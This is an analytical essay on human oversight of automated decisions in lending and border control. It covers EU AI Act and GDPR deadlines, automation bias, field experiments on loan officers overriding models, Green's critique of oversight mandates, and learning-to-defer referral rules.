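These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the first substantive amendment to the Act, came into force. It postponed the duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Until then, applicants have to rely mainly on the GDPR.

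High-risk systems already on the market before the new date are exempt until their design changes significantly, according to Modulos, which sells AI governance software. A bank that installs a credit model in November 2027 could therefore avoid Article 14 for years, depending largely on whether retraining the model counts as a significant change. Public authorities must bring their existing systems into line by 2 August 2030, even if the design hasn't changed significantly.

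AI in the EU's own large-scale IT systems, which include the Entry/Exit System and ETIAS, has an even later deadline. Such AI has until 31 December 2030 to comply if it is in service before 2 August 2027, under the article reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. If ETIAS launches in spring 2027, as Poland expects, any AI it uses could screen travellers for about three and a half years before having to meet the oversight rules.

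### A lender that follows the score 95% of the time

A lender that follows the bureau's score 95% of the time isn't necessarily drawing strongly on it, because lenders with very different practices can have the same 95% rate. Suppose two lenders each receive 1,000 applications, 300 with low scores and 700 with high ones.

| | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|
| Low scores refused | 300 of 300 | 250 of 300 |
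| High scores approved | 650 of 700 | 700 of 700 |
| Decisions that follow the score | 950 of 1,000 | 950 of 1,000 |

At lender A, a low score always leads to a refusal, and staff use other information only to refuse 50 more people. This is very close to what the German court found, so the bureau's score would almost certainly count as a decision. Lender B refuses 83% of people with low scores. That is probably not "almost all cases", but the CJEU didn't set a percentage, and a court could still conclude that B draws strongly on the score.

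Even lender A's officers might be reading every file carefully and agreeing with the score because it is accurate. The lender could test this by giving them copies of old files with only the score changed. If a higher score turned 90 out of 100 refusals into approvals, the score would clearly be determining the outcome. If it changed only ten, that would be good evidence that the officers were deciding from the rest of the file.

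### A reviewer with one minute per file

A loan officer has full authority to override the software, but she has only one minute for each of the 360 files she receives a day. Her authority meets one requirement in the 2018 guidelines, which also require her to consider the relevant data. In a minute she might notice that a debt belongs to someone with a different date of birth, but she can't read an employer's letter and check a year of bank statements.

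The software might still satisfy Article 14, since she understands the score and can override it. The problem is that the bank gives her too many files. A regulator would have a stronger case under Article 22 of the GDPR, because a person who has no time to consider the evidence adds little to an automated refusal by signing it.

The time she spends on each file may vary around the one-minute average. If she takes 30 seconds over each of 340 files, she has 190 minutes left for the other 20, or nine and a half minutes each. Those 20 applicants may well get a human decision, but the other 340 probably don't. Because Article 22 protects each person individually, the bank can't defend a 30-second refusal by pointing to the time she spent on somebody else's file. The bank would be safer treating the quick refusals as solely automated, making sure one of the exceptions covers them, and offering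 those applicants a proper review on request.

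## What people do with a machine's recommendation

Even a loan officer with enough time and full authority may accept a machine's score that the papers in front of her contradict, or reject one that is right. Psychologists have studied both mistakes for decades, mostly in laboratories, and economists have more recently looked for them in lenders' records.

### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias leads people to follow a machine's advice when other evidence contradicts it, or to do nothing because the machine gave no alert, as Green (2022) explains in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. A loan officer might follow a recommendation to refuse a man over a debt, even though the date of birth in his file shows that the debt belongs to someone else. A border officer might notice that a traveller looks nothing like her passport photograph but not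 stop her because the gate has opened. Green cites a study in which London police checking matches from a live face-recognition system believed them three times as often as the matches were correct.

Having a person check the advice may not improve decisions overall. Barot (2024), in *Human supervision and decision-support systems*, a review for the French data protection authority, describes a 2021 experiment in which Jacobs and colleagues asked clinicians to choose treatments for fictitious psychiatric patients. Clinicians who saw a machine's recommendation did no better overall than those who didn't, and both groups did worse than the machine alone. When the machine was wrong, clinicians who saw its recommendation made worse choices than those who decided without one.

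Bad advice may mislead people even when they think it came from a person. In another 2021 study that Barot summarises, Gaube and colleagues gave doctors diagnostic advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a person, though people had written all of it. The more expert doctors rated the "AI" advice lower, but bad advice made their diagnoses worse whichever label it had. Barot suggests this may simply be because the doctors saw the advice before forming their own view.

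*Algorithm aversion* is the opposite failure, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when following it would give better results. In a 2015 study by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who had seen a forecasting model make mistakes tended to prefer human forecasts, although the human error rate was up to twice as high. People seem to forgive a person's mistake more easily than a machine's. But someone who ignores a machine isn't necessarily averse to it. The Citigroup trader who clicked through an accurate pop-up may just have been used to pop-ups that didn't matter.

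The same officer can make both mistakes, depending on her working conditions. According to Barot, people follow a machine more closely when they have very little time or expect to be blamed for departing from it. An officer with one minute per file and a manager who questions every override has both reasons to agree with the machine.

*Selective adherence* means following advice that suits one's prior view and rejecting advice that doesn't. Suppose an officer distrusts self-employed people. If the software recommends refusing a plumber, she takes this as objective confirmation of her view, but if it recommends approving him, she finds something in his accounts to worry about. If few of her applicants are self-employed, her overall rate of agreement with the software will look ordinary.

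Green cites studies from several US jurisdictions in which judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. These judges had full authority to override the recommendations, and some of them used it in ways that added their own bias.

### How accurate an override has to be

An officer who wants to avoid all these mistakes has a harder task than it may seem, because most of the recommendations she sees will be right. Suppose a machine makes the correct choice between approving and refusing in 90 of 100 cases. An override reverses the choice, so:

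errors left = machine's errors − correct overrides + mistaken overrides

| What the officer does | Correct overrides | Mistaken overrides | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the machine | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Overrides 20 cases picked at random | 2 | 18 | 26 |
| Overrides 6 cases after finding a specific problem | 5 | 1 | 6 |

If both kinds of error are equally harmful, overriding helps only when more than half of the overrides are correct. The machine is wrong in only one case in ten, so the officer must be much better than chance at finding its mistakes. This gets harder as the machine becomes more accurate. At 98% accuracy, the cases she overrides must be more than 25 times as likely as average to contain a mistake.

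An officer can therefore be conscientious, disagree with the machine regularly and still make things worse.

### The European Commission's experiment

The European Commission's research centre tested whether professionals correct a machine that discriminates. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) report the experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

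In the first stage, 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany played applicants. They added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes, which stood in for performance at work. Another task stood in for repaying a loan. Each applicant received 100 units of experimental money, worth about 4.30 euros, which an imaginary project turned into 300. The applicant could then return all, some or none of the 300 to the lender.

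The researchers trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used each applicant's age, education, income, interview score, gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models didn't use gender or nationality.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 banking and human resources (HR) professionals each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to lend to or hire. The researchers assigned 460 of them to decide alone, 474 to see grades from a fair model and 477 to see grades from a generic one. They told both groups who saw grades which kind of model had produced them, and warned the generic model's group that relying on the grades might lead them to discriminate.

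The professionals also had a small financial incentive to pick the applicant who would do best. Bankers received whatever one of their chosen applicants had returned, and earned 4.40 euros on average. HR staff received four units for every sum that one of their chosen applicants had solved correctly, and earned 6.00 euros on average.

Participants followed the generic models as readily as the fair ones, despite the warning, but they didn't follow either very closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher than the other's, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by following the advice every time. As it was, they earned no more than people without advice.

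The advice still affected whom professionals chose. Without a model, they favoured women and Germans. With the fair models, they no longer favoured women, but their nationality bias didn't decrease. With the generic models, they favoured men and were also biased against Italians.

People mostly ignored the advice, but their choices overall still shifted in the direction it pointed, because a generic model recommends the man in nearly every pair of a man and a woman. If it changes only one choice in 20, and nearly all those changes favour men, hundreds of professionals will together pick noticeably more men.

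Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants overrode the fair models to suit their own preferences, and followed the generic models more often when those matched their preferences. This may be selective adherence, but that is less certain because participants' stated preferences affected their choices by the same amount whether or not they had a model. A banker who prefers Germans and never looks at the grades will agree more often with a model biased toward Germans. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people keep their biases when they get advice, but weaker evidence that they use the advice to justify them.

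In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals said they saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, even where these conflicted with their own idea of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the machine, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the study, calls for an oversight system that addresses both human and machine bias instead of relying on individual reviewers.

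These results come from an online task in which participants risked only a few euros. A bank employee who approves a bad loan may also have to explain it to her manager. Returning money in a game is also quite different from repaying a loan over three years.

The generic banking model was right about 92% of the time and the fair one about 85%. The researchers had too few applicants to set some aside for a separate test, so they repeatedly trained the models on part of the data and checked them on the rest. This is a reasonable substitute, but it may make a model look more accurate than it would be with new applicants. The benefit of always following the advice may therefore be smaller than it seems. This doesn't affect the finding that participants followed the fair and generic models equally.

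### What happened when lenders gave people more freedom

Unlike the Commission, real lenders can measure whether borrowers pay. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) studied 428 suppliers that in effect lend to other businesses by letting them pay for goods later. The suppliers subscribed to Credit2B, a service whose neural network scored each customer and recommended a credit limit.

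Costello and colleagues randomly gave about half the suppliers a slider to raise or lower the recommended credit limit if they had information about a customer that the model lacked. The others still saw a single number. After the slider appeared at the end of November 2018, the average gap between recommended and actual credit grew 18% more in the slider group than in the other. Total lending didn't rise more in the slider group, so those suppliers had mostly moved credit from some customers to others.

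Over the next two months, the slider group had a 13% larger fall in payment defaults. "Default" here includes bills that were only a few days late, but the slider group also had fewer bills that went to debt collectors.

Almost all of the improvement came from private firms without social media accounts. Suppliers with the slider did no better than those without it on listed companies or on private firms with such accounts, probably because public sources gave the model enough information about these customers. What suppliers learned by visiting a customer's warehouse or talking to its owner helped only where the model had little information.

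When several suppliers competed for the same customer, the slider group's extra freedom led to worse payment by customers. The suppliers may have accepted this to win business, since their orders grew much more than the other group's.

The random assignment makes this strong evidence, with some reservations. Two months is a short time to judge credit decisions. Costello and colleagues didn't register in advance which kinds of customer they would compare, which makes it easier to find a pattern by chance. Costello also sat on Credit2B's advisory board. Suppliers without the slider could still depart from the model to some extent, so the experiment compares more human discretion with less and doesn't show what would happen with none.

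### People against a machine in car loans

A large American car lender compared people and software more directly. From 2013, it randomly assigned each application to either a human underwriter or a program that decided alone. In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021) analysed about two million applications from 4,000 car dealers, which led to about 140,000 loans.

Profit was 26.4% on the loans that people approved and 2.7 percentage points higher on the loans that the program approved, an improvement of about 10%. The program's borrowers were also 1.6 percentage points less likely to default. These figures come from slides, but the abstract of the published version of *Rise of the Machines* gives the same improvements.

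Part of the explanation is that underwriters had a reason to approve bad loans. Dealers collect offers from several lenders, so an underwriter has to win the business as well as judge the risk. For high-risk borrowers, this lender required special approval and a higher interest rate if the loan was more than 125% of the car's value. Human underwriters approved riskier borrowers just below that limit than the program did, and charged them lower rates. Three years later, the default rate on these loans was 8 percentage points higher than on the program's loans just below the limit.

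The program's advantage over people was also larger for complex loans than for simple ones. Jansen and colleagues called a loan complex if its outcome was hard to predict, which was more likely when the borrower had a low income or a short credit history. People and the program performed about equally well on simple, low-risk loans.

The program's success has a drawback for borrowers, because it charged 0.44 percentage points more interest than people did, or 0.29 points more after adjustment for differences between the loans and borrowers. Some of the human decisions that the lender counts as errors gave cheaper loans to borrowers who repaid them.

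### Why the two experiments disagree

Costello and colleagues found that people helped most with customers about whom little is known, while Jansen and colleagues found that people did worst with borrowers who were hard to assess. These results are compatible because borrowers can be hard to assess for different reasons. A supplier who has dealt with a small firm every week for years knows things about it that aren't in any database. A car-loan underwriter who gets a form from a dealer has no such knowledge, and a short credit history gives him less to work with. Software can combine the few facts on the form more consistently than he can.

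The comparisons also differ, because the suppliers with the slider started from a machine's recommendation and changed it when they saw a reason to, while the car lender's human underwriters made the decision in place of the machine. So perhaps people shouldn't replace a good model but can improve its results when they have extra information.

In both experiments, people took bigger risks when they were competing for a customer. A lender that wants its staff to correct a model should therefore consider how it pays them as well as what they know.

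### More recent evidence from lenders

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found support for these explanations in loans approved in 2024 by a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. The company let an AI model decide alone from 2021, then brought people back in mid-2023. The model uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to lend, how much, for how long and at what rate. A loan officer then meets the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision.

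The officers often overruled the model, which had recommended refusing 61% of the loans they approved. Chen and colleagues compared the profit on each loan with an estimate of what the company would have earned on the model's terms. On average, the officers' changes cost about 0.5% of the amount lent. But the median change made almost no difference to profit, and the officers improved on the model in 52% of cases.

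Loan officers made better decisions when their notes contained information that is hard to put into a database, such as whether a borrower's family would support him or why somebody was suing him. They made worse decisions when they had a personal connection to the borrower, had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, or were deciding at the end of a Friday, when they might have had a weekly target to meet. They also did worse when the borrower's industry was unfamiliar, during busy hours and in the half hour before dinner.

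In July 2024 the company began to judge officers explicitly on how many of their loans defaulted. Afterwards, the officers' extra information was more useful and personal connections did less harm. But complexity and tiredness did more harm than before, perhaps because the officers had more to think about.

Chen and colleagues didn't have a randomised experiment, and they could only estimate what the model would have earned. They also looked only at approved loans, so officers get no credit for stopping bad loans that the model had recommended. The average also doesn't reflect why the company brought people back. Regulators had capped interest rates, so the model could no longer charge risky borrowers more, and it rejected so many that the business could hardly grow. A company might accept slightly less profit per loan to make many more loans.

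A field experiment called *The Power of Disagreement* had a more encouraging result. Tian Lu, one of the researchers, described it in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). Loan evaluators and an already very accurate algorithm did better together than either did alone. The improvement came from a few overrides, in cases where the algorithm's reasons seemed to contradict its recommendation or each other. Evaluators who could see those reasons chose better cases in which to disagree, though they didn't disagree much more often. They refused fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones.

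Lu also found that too much disagreement made decisions worse, as one would expect from the arithmetic of overrides. The interview contains no figures, so it doesn't show how large the improvement was.

| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues | More freedom to depart from a model, against less | More freedom was better on average, but worse where suppliers competed |
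| Jansen and colleagues | Human underwriters against a program | The program was better |
| Chen and colleagues | Officers' final terms against a model's recommendations | The model was slightly better on average, with wide variation |
| *The Power of Disagreement* | Evaluators with an algorithm, against either alone | The combination was better |

### Green's argument against relying on reviewers

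Green thinks that governments have built their rules on an ability most people don't have. He surveyed 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Governments permit risky algorithms on the condition that a person oversees individual decisions.
2. People can't reliably provide that oversight.
3. So the condition doesn't remove the risks.
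4. But it reassures officials and the public, and it lets those who chose the system pass the blame to those who operate it.
5. Therefore requiring oversight makes flawed systems easier to adopt without making them much safer.

His examples of the first premise include the GDPR and a Washington State law that lets agencies use face recognition for some high-impact decisions if a person meaningfully reviews them.

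For the second premise, he argues that each thing policies usually expect of a meaningful review is ineffective or very hard to achieve. Reviewers must be free to override the machine, but judges and others who have that freedom often use it badly. Reviewers must understand the system, but in several experiments explanations made people trust wrong advice more. They must weigh all the relevant information, but automation bias persists even after people are trained and explicitly told to check.

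Human oversight has an underlying problem that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation". An organisation usually adopts a machine because it performs a task better than the staff do, and then asks the same staff to catch the machine's mistakes. Green argues that judging whether a prediction is good can be harder than making one.

Green illustrates the fourth premise with *State v. Loomis*, a case about a score that estimated an offender's risk of committing another crime. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider such scores in sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score that can't change any sentence is useless. If it can change sentences, the court should have asked whether it was good enough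 to do so, instead of relying on judges to correct it.

### Blame for the nearest person

The other half of the fourth premise concerns responsibility. Green cites work by Elish (2019) and others on how people blame the operator when a technical system fails, although more powerful people have usually shaped the system and the conditions of its use.

His example is a Black man in Detroit whom police wrongly arrested after face-recognition software matched him to a suspect. The companies behind the software blamed the officers' investigation. The police chief called it sloppy work and said the face recognition hadn't failed, though he had admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time. The officers should have checked the match, but they hadn't chosen to buy such inaccurate software.

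A loan officer could easily end up in the same position. If her bank gives her 360 files a day, she has about one minute for each. If one of her refusals then leads to a scandal, the records will have her name on it, but they may not include who decided that one minute per file was enough.

The operator doesn't always take all the blame. Regulators could fine Knight and Citigroup because trading law makes firms responsible for having adequate controls, even when an individual trader or technician makes the mistake. Elish's point is therefore a warning about what tends to happen when the rules don't say who is responsible for the system.

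### Replies to Green

The lending studies suggest that the second premise is too broad. Suppliers with the slider improved on a neural network's decisions about little-known firms, and Lu's evaluators found some of an accurate algorithm's mistakes. Lu's result also goes against the claim that explanations don't help. Green himself mentions a child welfare office in Pennsylvania whose staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. It would be fairer to say that people rarely provide good oversight unless they have information the machine lacks, enough time and no strong reason to want a particular answer.

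This weaker premise is enough for much of his argument. Most laws require a reviewer but not those conditions, so an agency can comply while its reviewers achieve very little. But the weaker premise is a reason to improve review in some places, as well as to rely on it less.

Another reply is that human review may serve a purpose other than improving the machine's accuracy or a lender's profit. Most of the evidence measures only those improvements, but a refused applicant may want the chance to explain a bad year to someone who can act on the explanation. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, criticizes research on oversight for concentrating on the professional who uses the system and neglecting whether the person affected can understand and question the decision. A review could be worth having for that reason even if it left the number of errors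 unchanged, but it would be hard to defend on those grounds if it increased errors or if the reviewer had no time to listen.

The claim that oversight rules legitimise bad systems is also difficult to prove. Green supports it with cases, but there are counterexamples. The GDPR's restriction on solely automated decisions gave the woman in the SCHUFA case grounds to challenge a credit score, and gave the Dutch authority grounds to fine Uber. A rule that requires human involvement can make a system easier to challenge when that involvement is missing. Green could answer that the next company will hire people to click "confirm", so a lot depends on whether courts examine what those people do.

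Green also argues that some systems, such as police face recognition, would be unjust even if they made no mistakes, and that effective oversight would only make them harder to oppose. This argument doesn't depend on how well reviewers do their job. Better reviewers will appeal to people who accept face recognition in principle but seem a distraction to those who reject it, and experiments on overrides can't settle that disagreement.

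### Proof before use

Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The agency could use the algorithm only after a public review of that justification had approved it. Where a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, he would let the algorithm do most or all of the work. Where a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm isn't trustworthy, he would have people decide without it. In between, people would make most of the decisions, with an algorithm's help only as far as careful research shows a benefit.

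This puts a heavier burden of proof on algorithms than on people. In the Commission's experiment, professionals who decided alone favoured women and Germans, and nobody had required them to prove they were fair. An agency that rejects an imperfect algorithm may keep a worse process that has never had to pass a test.

The proposal also requires evidence that few organisations have. The Chinese lender is an exception, because it recorded what the model recommended, what the officer decided and how each loan turned out. Its evidence would probably not justify having an officer reconsider every loan, since officers' changes to the model's recommendations lost money on average. It might justify having officers review only the applicants they can learn something new about, preferably at times other than just before dinner.

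## Choosing which cases go to a person

If officers improve on the software only for some applicants, a lender could send them just those cases and let the software decide the rest. Engineers have worked on this idea since the 1950s. The hard part is knowing in advance which decisions a person will improve.

### From rejecting to deferring

Chow (1957) studied machines that read printed characters. He assigned losses to mistakes and to *rejection*, which means leaving a character unnamed, and looked for the system with the lowest expected loss. His *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the best rule for using this *reject option*, which amounts to a threshold on confidence. If a mistake has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of *c*, the machine should answer only when its chance of being right is at least 1 − *c*. Suppose *c* is 0.1 and the machine gives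 a character an 85% chance of being an 8. Answering has an expected loss of 0.15, which is more than 0.1, so the machine should reject the character and leave it to a person.

A fixed *c* implies that the person is equally good at every case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, give the example of a model that often misses a rare, colourless form of skin cancer. A reject option would send these patients to a doctor, but if the doctor misses this cancer even more often, the patients are better off with the model's uncertain answer. Madras and colleagues therefore proposed *learning to defer*, in which the system also learns where the reviewer is accurate. They proved that the reject option is the special case in which the reviewer's expected loss is the same for every case.

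*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) derives the best rule for referring cases when all mistakes are equally serious and the reviewer's time is ignored. The system should refer a case whenever the reviewer is at least as likely as the model to be right. A designer can also add a penalty for the reviewer's time.

Some researchers recommend training the model and the referral rule together. Suppose loan officers judge shop owners well and employees badly. A simple model trained on both groups may fit neither well. If the system refers shop owners to the officers, the model can specialise in employees.

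Madras and colleagues tested their method on data about US defendants, using a second program in place of a human reviewer. They gave this program extra information, then made it unreliable by reversing 30% of its decisions about younger defendants. The system learned to refer fewer young defendants to it, and the best combinations were more accurate than either program alone. This is good evidence that the method can learn where a reviewer is unreliable if the pattern of errors is stable, though real reviewers may be less predictable.

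### The referral rule

For a lender, the rule is to refer a case when the expected error cost that the reviewer removes exceeds the cost of the review. On the earlier figures, the bank earns 400 euros on a repaid loan and loses 3,600 on a default. If *p* is the probability of default, approving an applicant has an expected error cost of 3,600*p*, and refusing him has one of 400(1 − *p*), the profit lost if he would have repaid. The machine picks the cheaper option. If a reviewer removes a share *r* of the remaining cost and a review costs *k*, the bank should refer the case when:

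*r* × (the smaller of 3,600*p* and 400(1 − *p*)) > *k*

The table assumes that a review costs 40 euros and removes 20% of the error cost.

| Probability of default | Machine's choice | Expected error cost | Saving from review | Refer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Approve | €72 | €14 | No |
| 6% | Approve | €216 | €43 | Yes |
| 10% | Either | €360 | €72 | Yes |
| 30% | Refuse | €280 | €56 | Yes |
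| 60% | Refuse | €160 | €32 | No |

The referral band runs from about 5.6% to 50%. It extends much further above 10% than below because the cost of a wrong refusal falls slowly as *p* rises. The error cost peaks at 360 euros, so a reviewer who removes less than about 11% of it always saves less than 40 euros, and the bank shouldn't refer anyone to her.

The man with an 11% risk of default belongs in the band, since reviewing his application saves about 71 euros. But the bank in that example referred only applicants with a risk between 8% and 14%, which is hard to justify with these numbers. Review at 8% is worthwhile only if the reviewer removes about 14% of the error cost, and if she did equally well at every level of risk, the bank should refer applicants with a risk of up to 28%.

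She probably doesn't do equally well at every level of risk. To remove 20% of the error cost among 100 applicants with an 11% chance of default, she could approve 27 who repay and one who defaults. Among 100 applicants with a 40% chance, she could approve 21 who repay and one who defaults. The first group has eight good borrowers for every bad one and the second has only one and a half, so the same performance takes far more skill in the second. A bank should therefore measure *r* separately for different ranges of scores.

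The cost of a review also matters. At 300 euros a day per reviewer, a 48-minute review costs 40 euros and a 12-minute review costs 10 euros. The shorter review is worthwhile at the peak if it removes at least 2.8% of the error cost, though a reviewer will find less in 12 minutes than in 48.

These figures include only the lender's gains and losses. If a wrong refusal also costs the applicant 1,000 euros and the lender includes that loss, the band extends to about 86%.

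### When the scores are wrong

A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often the outcome occurs, so that about one in ten people with a score of 10% default. Without calibration, the bank refers the wrong people. Suppose an overconfident model gives a group of applicants a 4% risk of default, but 9% of them default. The bank calculates that reviewing one of them would save 29 euros, when it would actually save 65, so it approves them all automatically.

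Chow assumed that the designer knows the true probabilities, but *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out that this is rare in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. A bank could similarly use its records to set separate limits for automatic approval and automatic refusal.

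A lender could also correct the scores. If 9% of people with a score of 4% default, it can treat a score of 4% as 9%. But it can do this only for people who got loans.

*Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) proposes having experts grade some of the system's answers instead. The organisation then automates as much as it can while keeping the error rate among automated answers within a limit. For example, a lender could have officers grade 1,000 automatic decisions, find the lowest confidence threshold above which no more than 2% were wrong, and automate only the decisions above it. The confidence scores would then only need to rank cases correctly, which is often enough according to the survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021).

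*Drift*, a change in the cases or their outcomes, can undo this work without anyone noticing. Suppose wages and prices both rise by 20%. Borrowers are no better off, but a model trained on the old wages now puts a typical applicant's risk of default at 5% instead of 7%. That is below the referral band, so the bank approves him automatically. The officers' queue gets shorter, which looks like an improvement, and the bank may not discover the problem until defaults exceed its forecasts a year later.

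A model can also be right on average but badly wrong about one person, and its confidence doesn't allow for possible errors in the data. Suppose somebody else's unpaid debt is recorded against a woman by mistake, raising her estimated risk from 3% to 60%. At 60% a review would save only 32 euros on average, so the bank refuses her automatically, although an officer could have found the mistake.

Unfamiliar cases cause similar problems. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish *ambiguity rejection*, for cases where the model can't reliably tell the outcomes apart, from *novelty rejection*, for cases unlike anything in the training data. Many common models support only ambiguity rejection, because they learn to tell outcomes apart but don't learn what a normal case looks like. A credit model trained on employees might confidently refuse a retired farmer who owns valuable land but has almost no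 income.

### Why good probabilities aren't enough

Even with perfect calibration, following whoever is more confident can make decisions worse. In this invented example, a machine and an officer both estimate how likely each of 200 applicants is to repay.

| Estimates | Applicants | Number who repay |
|---|---|---|
| Both say 90% | 90 | 90 |
| One says 90%, the other 40% (ten each way) | 20 | 0 |
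| Both say 40% | 90 | 40 |

Suppose two assessors each estimate the chance that the same 200 borrowers will repay. Each gives 100 borrowers a 90% chance, and 90 of them repay. Each gives the other 100 a 40% chance, and 40 of them repay. Both are therefore calibrated, and each correctly predicts 150 outcomes. They disagree on 20 borrowers, all of whom default. In each disagreement, the assessor who says 90% is more confident, since a 40% chance of repayment means being only 60% sure of a default. Following the more confident assessor therefore gets all 20 wrong and reduces the number of correct predictions to 140.

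*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proves a general version of this. No fixed rule for combining calibrated probabilities is guaranteed to do at least as well as the less accurate party in every situation, unless the rule essentially always follows the same party. Combinations can still be useful. A lender with records of both sets of estimates would notice that the disputed applicants default, refuse all 20 and get 160 right. But it can't safely design a referral system from the model's scores alone.

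### Tired reviewers and fixed quotas

The share of errors that a reviewer corrects changes during the day. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) cites a mammogram study in which the share of cancers that radiologists caught (their recall) fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive readings. The paper proposes referral rules that account for how much work the reviewer has already done.

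If a loan officer removes 20% of the error cost in the morning but only 10% by late afternoon, no file is worth sending her late in the day, because even on a file at the peak she would save only 36 euros. The bank can hold the file until the next morning, but a border agency can't make a traveller wait overnight, so it would have to rotate its officers.

Organisations may also set the size of the band by how many cases their staff can review. In the methods tested in *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026), the designer picks the share of cases to refer, such as 10%, and sets the threshold to produce it. Suppose a lender has only enough reviewers for applicants between 8.3% and 25%. Narrowing the band to that range has the same effect as raising the cost of a review from 40 euros to 60, so an applicant at 6% gets no review even though one would be worth the 40 euros.

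That may be a sensible use of a limited budget, but managers may come to assume that the software can safely decide every case outside the band. If a recession doubles the number of doubtful applicants, a fixed 10% referral rate leaves the software to decide the extra ones. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) warns that referring too few cases leaves unreliable predictions in use, and recommends checking whether the chosen rate does so.

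### Other reasons to refer a case

Uncertainty is only one possible trigger, and others can catch some of the mistakes it misses.

| Trigger | Example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | A loan above 50,000 euros | Mistakes in small cases |
| Novelty | An applicant unlike any past borrower | Mistakes about ordinary people |
| Disagreement between models | One model estimates 5%, another 18% | Mistakes both models make |
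| Random sampling | One automatic decision in 100 | Nearly all individual mistakes |
| The person's request | A refused applicant says the debt isn't hers | People who don't know they can ask |

The stakes trigger follows from the referral rule. If profit and loss scale with loan size, a loan ten times as large is worth reviewing once its default risk reaches about 0.6%. For a loan a tenth of the original size, the error cost peaks at 36 euros, so a 40-euro review is never worthwhile.

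In trading, stakes are probably the most useful trigger. Nobody can review each child order (one of the small orders that a program splits a large parent order into) in time, but a firm can require a second person to approve any parent order above a certain value. Novelty can help if the program pauses a whole strategy when prices swing more than they did in any test, and a trader then decides whether to restart it. Disagreement is useful for checking inputs. For example, a comparison with the previous day's price would have exposed the price of −1 in Citigroup's software.

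Border gates already refer travellers to an officer when the face match is uncertain. Adding random checks would help little, because impostors are so rare. In the earlier example, the gates admitted one impostor among more than 99,000 people. Checking one in 200 of those people would roughly double the officer's workload, with about a 1 in 200 chance of catching the impostor. A second face-matching program from a different supplier might help more, since it could compare every pair of pictures and refer only the travellers on whom the two programs disagree.

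Lenders have time to combine several triggers. A referral band could send doubtful scores to a person, a size limit could do the same for large loans, and review requests would bring in applicants with information the model lacks. Random sampling works better here than at the border because mistakes are more common. If 3% of 17,000 automatic decisions a day are wrong, a 1% sample contains about five mistakes, and within a month the lender would have a fair estimate of the error rate. But to find out whether refused applicants would have repaid, the lender has to lend to some of them. At a 20% risk of default, it loses 400 euros on average on each of these loans.

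### Experiments with real reviewers

Most tests of referral systems assume that people judge a referred case as they would without a machine. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, checked this assumption with 259 clinicians who treat patients with acute breathing failure. The patients could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of these, and each condition needed its own treatment.

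Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. One group saw all of the AI's predictions. For the other group, the system withheld every wrong prediction and a few correct ones, and displayed a message that the model "defers to you". The table covers the conditions for which the system withheld, or would have withheld, its prediction.

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
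|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions stopped the unneeded treatments but not the missed ones. The increase in missed treatments was statistically significant. Overall accuracy was still seven points lower than without AI, but that difference wasn't significant. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a missing prediction for a condition as a sign that the patient didn't have it, although they had all confirmed that it didn't mean this. The effect was much smaller among clinicians who had used such tools before, but that comparison was exploratory.

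Visa officers might make the opposite mistake if they treat the software's failure to approve someone as a reason for suspicion. Either way, a referral can influence the reviewer even without a recommendation. The experimental setup also favored the system, because the researchers used the correct diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold, while a real system would miss some of its mistakes.

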